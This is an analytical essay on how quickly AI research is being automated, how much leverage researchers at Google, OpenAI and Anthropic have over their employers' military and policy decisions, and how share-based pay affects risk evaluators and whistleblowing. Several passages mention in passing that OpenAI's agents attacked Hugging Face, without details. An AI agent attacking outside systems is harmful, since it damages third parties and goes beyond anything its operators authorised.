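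The contrast between Google's steady index and Anthropic's doubling is harder to explain, since both are meant to track how capable the models are. Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than Google is. The contrast also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the trend in Anthropic's public models could be read as one jump with no change in the underlying rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included.

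The companies also have reasons to prefer certain results. OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits when its own figures make Codex look useful, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* observes. But selling Codex can't be the only motive, since Kahn reports that OpenAI published its September figures alongside a warning from its chief scientist, who hopes the industry slows down. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because fast progress attracts investors but also brings the company closer to its own safety threshold and gives competitors a reason to study its methods.

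All of the companies also have to keep recruiting researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". The evidence supports this, but a company that hoped to replace its researchers in two years would also want them to believe it.

### The comparison with AI 2027, and forecasts of full automation

The multipliers in *AI 2027*, 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027, cover only algorithms, while METR's figure of 1.9 covers overall progress. A rough conversion is possible. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. If algorithms make up half of progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and the other half, computing power, grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as they used to:

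*0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7*

With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.6. Anthropic in October 2026 therefore falls between the story's two values, at a stage when the staff in the story were still useful.

Forecasts of how long full automation will take have become much shorter. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is later than both. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the details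 of METR's analysis are redacted.

Well-informed people have recently been wrong about this by a wide margin. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That was too low, but forecasts based on one year of data from one company could easily be too high.

OpenAI's success rates show how much the date of full automation depends on its definition. Between March and October, an agent's chance of finishing a two-to-four-hour task rose from 23% to 46%, which means the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would reach 90% in early 2028 but 99% only in mid-2029. Two data points can't establish a trend, and these are short tasks with researchers on hand. But if the projection held, people who catch the failures would still have leverage for more than a year after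 agents reached 90%.

### Who is still hard to replace

The researchers best protected from replacement for now are those who choose the questions, notice which results matter and know when to abandon an approach that only partly works. People who can tell good AI work from bad are similarly protected. At OpenAI, the effort going into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. Some of the increase came from new hires and from staff who moved into safety work after the attack on Hugging Face. Demand for people who can check AI work is growing, but this is partly a reaction to the attack and could fade.

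Engineers who write the code that serves models also look safe, since agents succeed in only 25% of such tasks. But they may be replaced sooner than researchers who rely on research taste. A company can measure within minutes whether serving code runs correctly and quickly, and use the results to train AI to write it, but it can't measure research taste that quickly.

People who do well-defined tasks set by someone else are the least protected. They watch training runs, fix broken infrastructure or write experiments to a senior colleague's specification, and many are probably junior. Contractors who do routine analysis are also exposed. If these people threatened to resign, a lab could increasingly hand their tasks to AI agents, at least while enough senior staff stayed to direct the agents.

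Junior researchers learn judgement from failed experiments. If agents run those experiments instead, fewer people will develop the skills that are still scarce. Today's senior researchers may then stay hard to replace for longer, unless AI acquires those skills first.

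## What staff pressure has changed at AI companies

The people who choose experiments and judge results are still hard to replace, so their employers probably make some concessions to them. It is hard to tell how often, because executives rarely admit that staff forced them to back down, and they usually have other reasons too, such as bad publicity or a new law. The best evidence comes from disputes, mostly at Google and OpenAI, in which staff asked for something specific and the company then made a decision.

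### Project Maven and the 2024 firings

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage for targeting, through Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, some threatened to resign, and several did. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The protest also led Google to publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Outside criticism probably helped, but staff pressure explains a reversal so soon after the resignations much better than anything else does.

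Palantir took over the contract, so the Pentagon still got the work done. According to Lovely, Maven later became the Pentagon's route for using Anthropic's models on classified work. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. The protest therefore kept Google wary of military work for about seven years but did not prevent the use of AI in targeting.

In 2024, Google employees protested against a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google fired 50 of the protesters and kept the contract. They could embarrass the company, but there is no sign that it found them hard to replace.

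Google had also made protests harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees have less reason to risk being the first to protest when they can't easily find out how many colleagues agree with them.

### The Pentagon's demands in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and told the company to drop two limits from its contract, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Lovely notes that the government had previously used this label only on companies tied to hostile states.

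Employees at other companies tried to stop their employers from accepting the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences" and refuse too. It began with 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures by March 10, and the total later passed 1,000. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports a second letter from unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

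On February 27 Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to enforce them by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models, and by keeping the models in the cloud and out of weapons. The same day, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which allowed "all lawful use".

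OpenAI staff objected to the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's work on hardware and robotics, left. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. This retreat may have been a response to the boycott as much as to the staff's anger, since both put pressure on the company at the same time.

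Google was the last to decide and conceded less to its staff. In late April, more than 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified agreement within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The agreement says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that it doesn't bind the Pentagon to those limits. It also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

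By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements on classified work with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Of the companies the letters addressed, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that staff pressure works, because its chief executive publicly defended the same limits. Its researchers seem to have had more influence afterwards. Curi reports that they complicated the company's efforts to settle with the Pentagon, so even employees who agree with their leaders can make it harder for those leaders to change their minds.

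### A campaign to win over one person

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how such a campaign fails. Alex Turner, a research scientist there, spent months trying to stop Google from signing. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive each AI team. If ten of those people quit, or perhaps just one, that might be enough to matter to Google.

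That person was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had publicly criticised the government's immigration raids, and in 2018 had signed a pledge never to support autonomous weapons. Turner and some friends collected about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google's research division to show Dean that colleagues would back him.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight arrangements. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had not dealt with it when Google signed. Turner believes the campaign may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but it did not change Google's decision. Turner resigned.

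Turner's theory about star researchers is still untested, because nothing public suggests that Dean left Google in August over the Pentagon deal or that he offered to stay if Google dropped it.

The idea behind it is simple, though. A purely self-interested company gives in when

*chance that staff carry out their threat × loss if they do > cost of giving in*

An example with invented numbers shows why a long list of signatures can achieve so little. Suppose refusing the Pentagon would cost a company $150 million in lost business. If 600 people sign a letter, each has a 2% chance of resigning over it, and each resignation costs the company $5 million, the expected loss is $60 million. If two leading researchers each have a 50% chance of leaving, at a cost of $200 million each, the expected loss is $200 million. The company should then ignore the letter and listen to the two researchers.

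Giving in to staff would also have cost Google much more in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018, Google could drop Maven and lose one contract. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Google had reason to fear for its other government business. In the example, even the two star researchers would have failed if refusing would have cost $1 billion.

Nolan's sources say layoffs have made technology workers easier to ignore. A Google DeepMind researcher said that automation is reducing headcounts across the industry, which makes it harder for staff to push back. If so, automation reduces researchers' influence before it can do their jobs, because it first threatens the engineers whose signatures made the Maven petition so large.

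### The union at Google DeepMind

After letters failed, some of Google DeepMind's British staff tried to form a union. In April, 98% of Communication Workers Union members at the company backed the effort, according to Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts*. Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show how much support the organisers have among the whole staff.

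In early May they asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite. They want a promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refused, they would consider protests and secret "research strikes".

Google refused voluntary union recognition on May 20 but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as box-ticking. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout and has listened to employees on both sides.

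On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition, for confirmation that they have enough support to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The organisers expect the ballot in the coming months, and the law would require Google to respect the result. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify for membership, although *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a figure of 1,200 for the London office.

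Even if the staff win the ballot and Google has to bargain with their union, it might still be able to refuse to discuss the military work that led them to organise. Steinhorn reports that management now argues employees can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company accepts.

Staff could still get round this limit by threatening to strike. The company worries so much about losing people that it has not had layoffs for years, according to Steinhorn, and new recruits struggle to catch up because the models change so quickly. Sofia Liguori, a former research engineer who took part in the union effort, argues that the companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance, but she also said that staff are not close to striking. A secret research strike would be hard to use as a threat, because managers have to notice a loss before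 it can change their minds, and the tactic is meant to hide who is causing it.

British law may help the union more than the researchers' scarcity does. In November, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, because a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### The lifetime ban on criticism

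Staff have made more progress with a demand that would require little of Google. Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, she began a one-person "sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to stop working (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October, one of two researchers who left that month over the company's military work.

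Liguori then made public her employment contract, which had a clause banning her from criticising the company for life. Other employees found similar clauses in their own contracts. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and some compared the rule to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

Google has removed the ban on criticizing the company after leaving from its contracts for new staff. An executive also told employees that Google does not apply the ban to people who have left, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Current staff want the ban removed from existing contracts too, so that they don't have to rely on an executive's assurance. Steinhorn reports that by December 1 Google was looking into changing those contracts.

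Google has not said exactly when it changed the contracts for new staff, so the change may have started before the protest. British law already protects some people who disclose wrongdoing, even after they leave, so the clause may have been partly unenforceable. Google therefore gave up little by removing it. One of the employees suspected that the clause was really meant to intimidate people. If that is right, removing it could matter a lot to staff who know something the public should hear. OpenAI had made a similar concession after the dispute over Kokotajlo's shares in 2024.

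### OpenAI's political decisions

Researchers at OpenAI appear to have had more success in the autumn of 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group. Some researchers criticised the group openly, and Brockman dropped the donation. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Curi reports that employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers.

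Curi doesn't say how many critics there were but describes them as a small group of elite researchers. They could threaten to leave or to keep criticising the company in public, where they have large audiences. An OpenAI investor said that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a company's investors think its researchers have leverage.

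OpenAI explains the change differently. A spokesperson said that debate inside the company is healthy, but its policies depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is improving. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now think some regulation is inevitable and would rather shape it than fight it. All three explanations could be true. A company that already expected an audit law would lose little by supporting one its researchers wanted.

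Officials in Washington think the researchers have influence, and some resent it. They complain that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner, citing a voluntary safety accord it had just signed with the President.

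The complaint is useful evidence of the researchers' influence because people who dislike that influence have no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But the people complaining see only what the company shows them in negotiations, and an executive who wants to reject a deal can blame the researchers.

On October 1 OpenAI fired the three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi takes the firings as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent is limited. If the accusation is accurate, though, they may have been only about secrecy. OpenAI let its researchers attack a political group in public but fired people it accused of mishandling information, which suggests that it tolerates opinions much better than disclosures. Employees who want to use inside information as leverage therefore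 take a much bigger risk than those who only argue.

### Whether to leave or stay

Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

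People who leave can speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, resigned from Google in 2023 so he could warn about AI without considering the effect on the company. Liguori did more to change Google's contracts by resigning and talking to the press than she had from inside. Leaving also deprives the company of a person's skill, though that skill may speed up a competitor's work if the person joins one.

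Staying in a job helps others only if the person eventually uses the influence it gives them. Turner asked many senior people with a reputation for caring about AI ethics to act, and nearly all declined. Lovely suggests that Hassabis may have given up some of his principles to stay "in the room where it happens". A researcher can always find a reason to save an objection for a more important dispute, but if their work is automated before that dispute arises, the objection will have much less effect.

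One argument for staying at a lab is that replacements may be less likely to push for safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 would support a demand for more safety testing. If 100 of those 300 leave, and only 10% of their replacements would support the demand, the number of supporters falls to 210. The next petition would then have fewer supporters, and a chief executive who wanted to skip a test would meet less resistance.

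Insiders also add weight to what outsiders say, as Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic did. The employees who say they changed OpenAI's position on regulation were still working there. The union at Google DeepMind lost a supporter when Liguori resigned, because only current staff can vote in the ballot.

Whether a researcher should leave probably depends more on the kind of work they do than on either general argument. A safety researcher's departure hardly slows the company and may make it more dangerous, because nobody else is looking for the same problems. Bengio's appeal makes more sense for capabilities researchers who worry about safety than for those who test models for deception, unless the company ignores the testers' findings.

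Staff who leave at the same time hurt a company more than staff who leave one by one. A call to leave is more likely to change a decision if staff agree in advance on what would make them go, such as an end to outside audits, and tell their employer, so that the company knows what it could concede to keep them.

### Which demands succeed

Companies have mostly granted demands that cost them little:

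| Demand | Who pressed for it | What agreeing would cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands of signatories, several resignations | One contract | Google let it expire |
| Drop the Israeli cloud contract, 2024 | Protesters, 50 of whom lost their jobs | Google's share of $1.2 billion | Google kept it |
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, 2026 | More than 100 signatories, at least one resignation | The contract, and a risk of punishment | OpenAI signed, then promised changes |
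| Refuse classified military work, Google, 2026 | More than 600 signatories | The contract, and a risk of punishment | Google signed |
| End the lifetime ban on criticism, 2026 | Dozens of staff, one former employee | Almost nothing | Google changed new contracts |
| Stop funding a political group, 2026 | Some OpenAI researchers | Some political influence | Brockman dropped a $25 million gift |
| Support state regulation, 2026 | Some OpenAI researchers | Audits and disclosure | OpenAI backed two bills |

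The size of a protest explains little about how much it achieves. A few researchers at OpenAI seem to have achieved more than 600 signatories did at Google, perhaps because they were harder to replace, and perhaps because they asked for less. Project Maven is the main example of staff making executives give up something they clearly wanted to keep, and it happened before the companies competed so hard for government work. The OpenAI revolt of 2023 was a bigger victory, but the staff were fighting to bring back their chief executive.

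These cases probably understate the staff's influence, because the table can include only disputes that became public. A chief executive who expects resistance may drop a plan before anyone writes a letter. The table also can't show how much worse a contract would have been without the protests. On the other hand, employees and journalists like stories in which workers change a company's plans, so they may credit workers with decisions that executives had already made.

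### Nobody has yet bargained over automation

None of these demands would slow the automation of AI research. The closest to an exception is the "pacing the frontier" petition, which called for a slower pace across the industry but did not make anyone's work conditional on one company's automation plans. In July 2026, 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for protection against layoffs, and more than 100 rallied outside the company's headquarters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). A company could grant that protection and still automate the work by continuing to pay people whose contribution it no longer needed.

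The Google DeepMind organisers want a say in how the company develops AI. They told Steinhorn that they should unionise now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. They plan to use their leverage before automation removes it, but they don't plan to use it to stop that automation.

Part of the reason is probably that automation is hard to organise against. With the Pentagon contract, staff had a yes-or-no question, a deadline and an opponent. Automation comes gradually, through better tools, and no single tool seems like the obvious one to refuse. Automation is also the companies' main goal, as Lovely points out.

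The researchers also like the tools, and many at OpenAI would rather lose colleagues than their best agents. A researcher who stopped using agents would fall behind colleagues and barely delay automation, so even those who would prefer that everyone stopped have good reason to continue. A union could in principle solve this problem by negotiating a rule for everyone, such as a requirement that people choose and review the most important experiments. No union at a frontier company has publicly asked for such a rule.

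## Whether company shares tie researchers to their firms

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which would probably lose value if the companies stopped building or releasing new models. Researchers who bargained for slower automation would therefore be putting their own savings at risk. The conflict is sharpest for risk evaluators, the employees who test a new model and advise on whether it is safe to release. If they warn that a model is unsafe and the company listens, they can lose a lot of money. Critics want companies to pay risk evaluators the same total amount, but all in cash.

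### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would cost little. If a company had 50 evaluators who each received $600,000 a year in shares, the switch would take $30 million a year. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in a single quarter, so $30 million would be less than half a percent of its annual staff spending at that rate. Anthropic could even afford to replace all its employees' shares with cash. That would have taken another $1.1 billion in the same quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion.

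Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Safety testers clearly do, but the leaders who can overrule them hold far more shares. A capabilities researcher may also be the first to notice a model behaving strangely. If a company gave only its safety staff cash instead of shares, colleagues might see them as outsiders and take their warnings less seriously.

Some employees who hold shares say that the money hardly enters their minds when they argue for something that would cost the company a lot, and that the opinions of friends and colleagues distort their judgement far more. They may be right about the influence of colleagues, but people are bad at noticing their own biases, and a company can change how it pays its staff much more easily than it can change whom they socialise with.

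Others point out that one employee's daily work has almost no effect on the share price. This is usually a good answer, but it is a poor one when a safety researcher has to tell Congress whether the company's main project should stop, because that testimony could affect the price.

Shares can also make a warning more persuasive. An evaluator who says "this will cost me as much as it costs you" may convince colleagues who would ignore someone with nothing to lose. The effect on the public is probably the opposite. Many people already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, so they have more reason to trust a warning from someone who owns no shares. Even where shares do add weight to a warning, this doesn't answer the critics, who worry about the warnings that shareholders never give.

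A person who takes a job at Anthropic to help shape Claude's values might accept the shares for security, the freedom to leave later and money for good causes. The employee can plan to give them up if the job becomes more influential, but influence tends to grow slowly, and by the time it matters the shares may be worth much more and be harder to give up. Refusing shares could also weaken safety research. If safety staff had to take a pay cut to avoid the conflict of interest, some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. The critics' proposal avoids this only if the cash matches the value of the shares.

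Anthropic already applies the principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "financially disinterested". But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. If so, people who would lose a great deal from a fall in the share price can overrule the disinterested trustees.

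### Quitting, slowing down and cashing out

Researchers who still hold shares lose money if a slowdown lowers the price. Those who have sold enough shares can quit more easily, because they no longer need the salary. But they would forfeit any unvested shares by leaving, which gives them a reason to stay.

Three invented researchers show how much the mix matters:

| Researcher | Not yet vested | Vested but unsold | Cash from past sales | Loss from resigning now | Loss from a 10% fall in the company's value |
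|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hire | $4 million | $0 | $0 | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Veteran | $1 million | $20 million | $0 | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| Veteran who has sold | $1 million | $5 million | $15 million | $1 million | $0.6 million |

The new hire would lose ten times as much by resigning as from a 10% fall in the share price. This researcher might support a pause but would find it very expensive to resign in protest. The veteran with unsold shares would lose twice as much from the fall as by resigning, and so can afford to resign over a military contract but has more to lose if the company agrees to slow down. The veteran who has sold is the freest of the three, because neither resigning nor a fall in the share price would reduce their $15 million.

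The figures in the last column apply only if the fall happens. If a veteran's objection has a 1% chance of causing it, the expected loss is only $21,000, which would hardly deter someone with $20 million from speaking up. A chief executive who decides to stop a release faces the whole loss. The conflict of interest therefore grows with a person's influence, and is strongest for the few people who can stop a release. That is a reason to start the cash proposal at the top of the company, even though it would be hardest to introduce there.

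### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

A sale of staff shares was pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put the purchase in doubt. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Altman returned, and the sale later went ahead.

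Staff had a financial reason to sign, since their shares might have become worthless if the company had collapsed. They had other reasons too. The board gave almost no explanation, so even employees who cared about its safety mission had little to weigh against Altman's record. Many admired Altman, and staff did not want to be left behind in an empty company. Some employees later described pressure from colleagues to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal as a board member and then signed the letter. He knew about the company's finances when he voted, so the share sale alone does not explain why he changed his mind.

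Because nearly everyone signed, the letter can't show how much the money mattered. If only 60% had signed, it might have been possible to compare people who had a lot to sell with people who had joined too recently to sell anything.

The shares probably made it easier for the staff to act together. A joint walkout is hard to organise when people want different things, but in November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI would have gained from the same outcome. Shares can therefore add to staff's leverage, but only for demands that protect the share price. A campaign to delay a profitable model would go against the staff's shared interest in that price.

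### Google's pay rises at DeepMind

Google used pay to keep DeepMind in 2017, according to a *New York Times* account that Lovely quotes. The founders had grown worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away. They and their staff stayed after Google raised their salaries and stock awards.

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the money kept the founders at Google. Google also owned DeepMind and paid for its computing power, so the founders could not simply take the laboratory with them. Even after the pay rises, the two sides kept discussing more independence for DeepMind until Google ended the talks in 2021.

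In 2014 the same founders had put principle ahead of money. Lovely recounts that they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much as Google's, because Mark Zuckerberg refused to accept an independent ethics board. It is more likely that the choice had become harder by 2017 than that they had come to care more about money. They could refuse Facebook and still have a well-funded laboratory, but following their principles in 2017 might have meant giving it up.

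The higher stock awards meant the rest of the staff would give up more money by leaving, but gave them no say over how Google used their work. A company facing a similar revolt today could also raise stock awards, which would probably cost it less than changing its plans.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Employees who resign normally lose their unvested shares but are then free to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also put departing employees' vested shares at risk. To be sure of keeping them, employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and they were not allowed to reveal that promise. OpenAI also decided who could take part in its share sales, so it could threaten to exclude people.

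Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released most former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The next month, OpenAI said former employees would have the same access to share sales as current ones.

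The terms could be effective without being enforced. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed and then kept quiet about something they wanted to say. The threat also affected the leverage researchers get from what they know, so it could have kept them quiet long after automation had made their labour unnecessary.

Former employees who still own shares can lose money if their criticism hurts the company, but they now lose it through a fall in the shares' value, which affects every shareholder. A company that can cancel one critic's shares has much more power over that person. In the example, the veteran with unsold shares would lose $2.1 million from a 10% fall in value but $20 million from cancellation.

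### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. New employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed six months, so he gave up all of his, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Other researchers had resigned over safety, mostly from Google, but Axios notes that they left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's loss made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. It was the costly signal that defenders of share pay describe, although he sent it by giving up his shares.

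Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. He criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and a public panic about AI, or a law that slowed down the whole industry, would probably reduce the value of those shares, though a cynic could say that attacking Anthropic helps its main competitor. The OpenAI shares may also have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic shares. Axios doesn't report how much either holding was worth, so it is unclear how large a sacrifice he made.

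Coxon's case shows that unvested shares do not keep everyone at a company. It provides little evidence of how many people do stay for them, because someone who wants to resign but waits two months for the shares doesn't make the news.

### Studies of shares and whistleblowing

Other industries offer larger samples. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied whether companies that misstate their accounts use stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. False accounts usually exaggerate profits and push the share price up, so employees with options gain until the misreporting is discovered.

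The sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted options on an average of 2.49% of their shares to ordinary staff, compared with 1.62% at similar companies without such allegations. The accused companies also granted more in this period than they had in other years.

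The comparison among the accused companies is more relevant to AI. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did. Call and colleagues conclude that options discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing.

Options were not assigned at random, so something else could explain the pattern. Companies whose share prices are rising fast may give out more options and also have happier staff, who are less inclined to complain. At some of the companies, few employees may have known about the false accounts. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and said more research was needed to rule out other explanations.

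Fear of dismissal can also keep people quiet, even if they hold no shares. In AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), Rajgopal says that no one spoke up about the scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, which involved 5,300 employees, because they feared losing their jobs. Paying an AI company's evaluators in cash instead of shares would not reduce that fear.

Later research mostly agrees. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, their companies did more to make profits look better. The companies did this mainly by changing business decisions, such as when to spend money, and less by adjusting the accounts. The link was stronger where the options gave staff a bigger incentive, and weaker where outsiders watched the company closely.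 Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link.

The finding about real decisions may carry over to AI better than the one about fraud. An AI company can please its shareholders without falsifying anything, for example by shortening a round of safety tests to release a model before the end of the quarter, and staff who own shares have a reason not to object. More encouragingly, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that the people who check a company's reports do so more closely when ordinary staff receive large grants of equity. Outside audits of AI companies might similarly offset some of the effect of shares.

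The effect of shares on staff may depend on when staff can sell them, as well as on how many they own. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a 2018 finding by Rose, Brink and Norman that unrestricted stock, which holders can sell freely, makes people less likely to blow the whistle. One possible reason is that people who can sell soon have to keep quiet only until the sale, whereas people who must hold their shares for years will lose money anyway if the truth comes out later.

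Shares might also encourage whistleblowing, because a company is worth more in the long run if someone stops a fraud early. The same could apply to an AI disaster that would ruin the company. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does to other people. Suppose releasing a model has a 95% chance of raising the company's value by 20% and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that wipes it out. The shareholders' expected gain is 14% (0.95 × 20% − 0.05 × 100%). An employee thinking only about the shares would favor the release, even if the disaster would kill thousands of people.

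### What staff now hold

Anthropic's stock-market listing has made these incentives much larger. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, staff held about $232 billion in options and promised shares, or roughly $44 million per employee, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*

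That average overstates what employees will keep. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gets the total by adding 1.77 billion options to 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and multiplying by $83. But employees have to pay an average of $2.91 per share to turn options into shares, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). That takes about $5 billion off the total, and tax will take far more.

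The wealth is also very unequal. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million, while Fore cites at least 400 for the second group. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the typical one has close to $10 million. That is enough to stop working, but for most employees it is still only on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its earnings for 2026. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

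For now, most of Anthropic's staff resemble the veteran with unsold shares. The limits on sales stop them from protecting themselves against a fall in the share price, but don't make it more expensive to resign, because people keep their vested shares when they leave.

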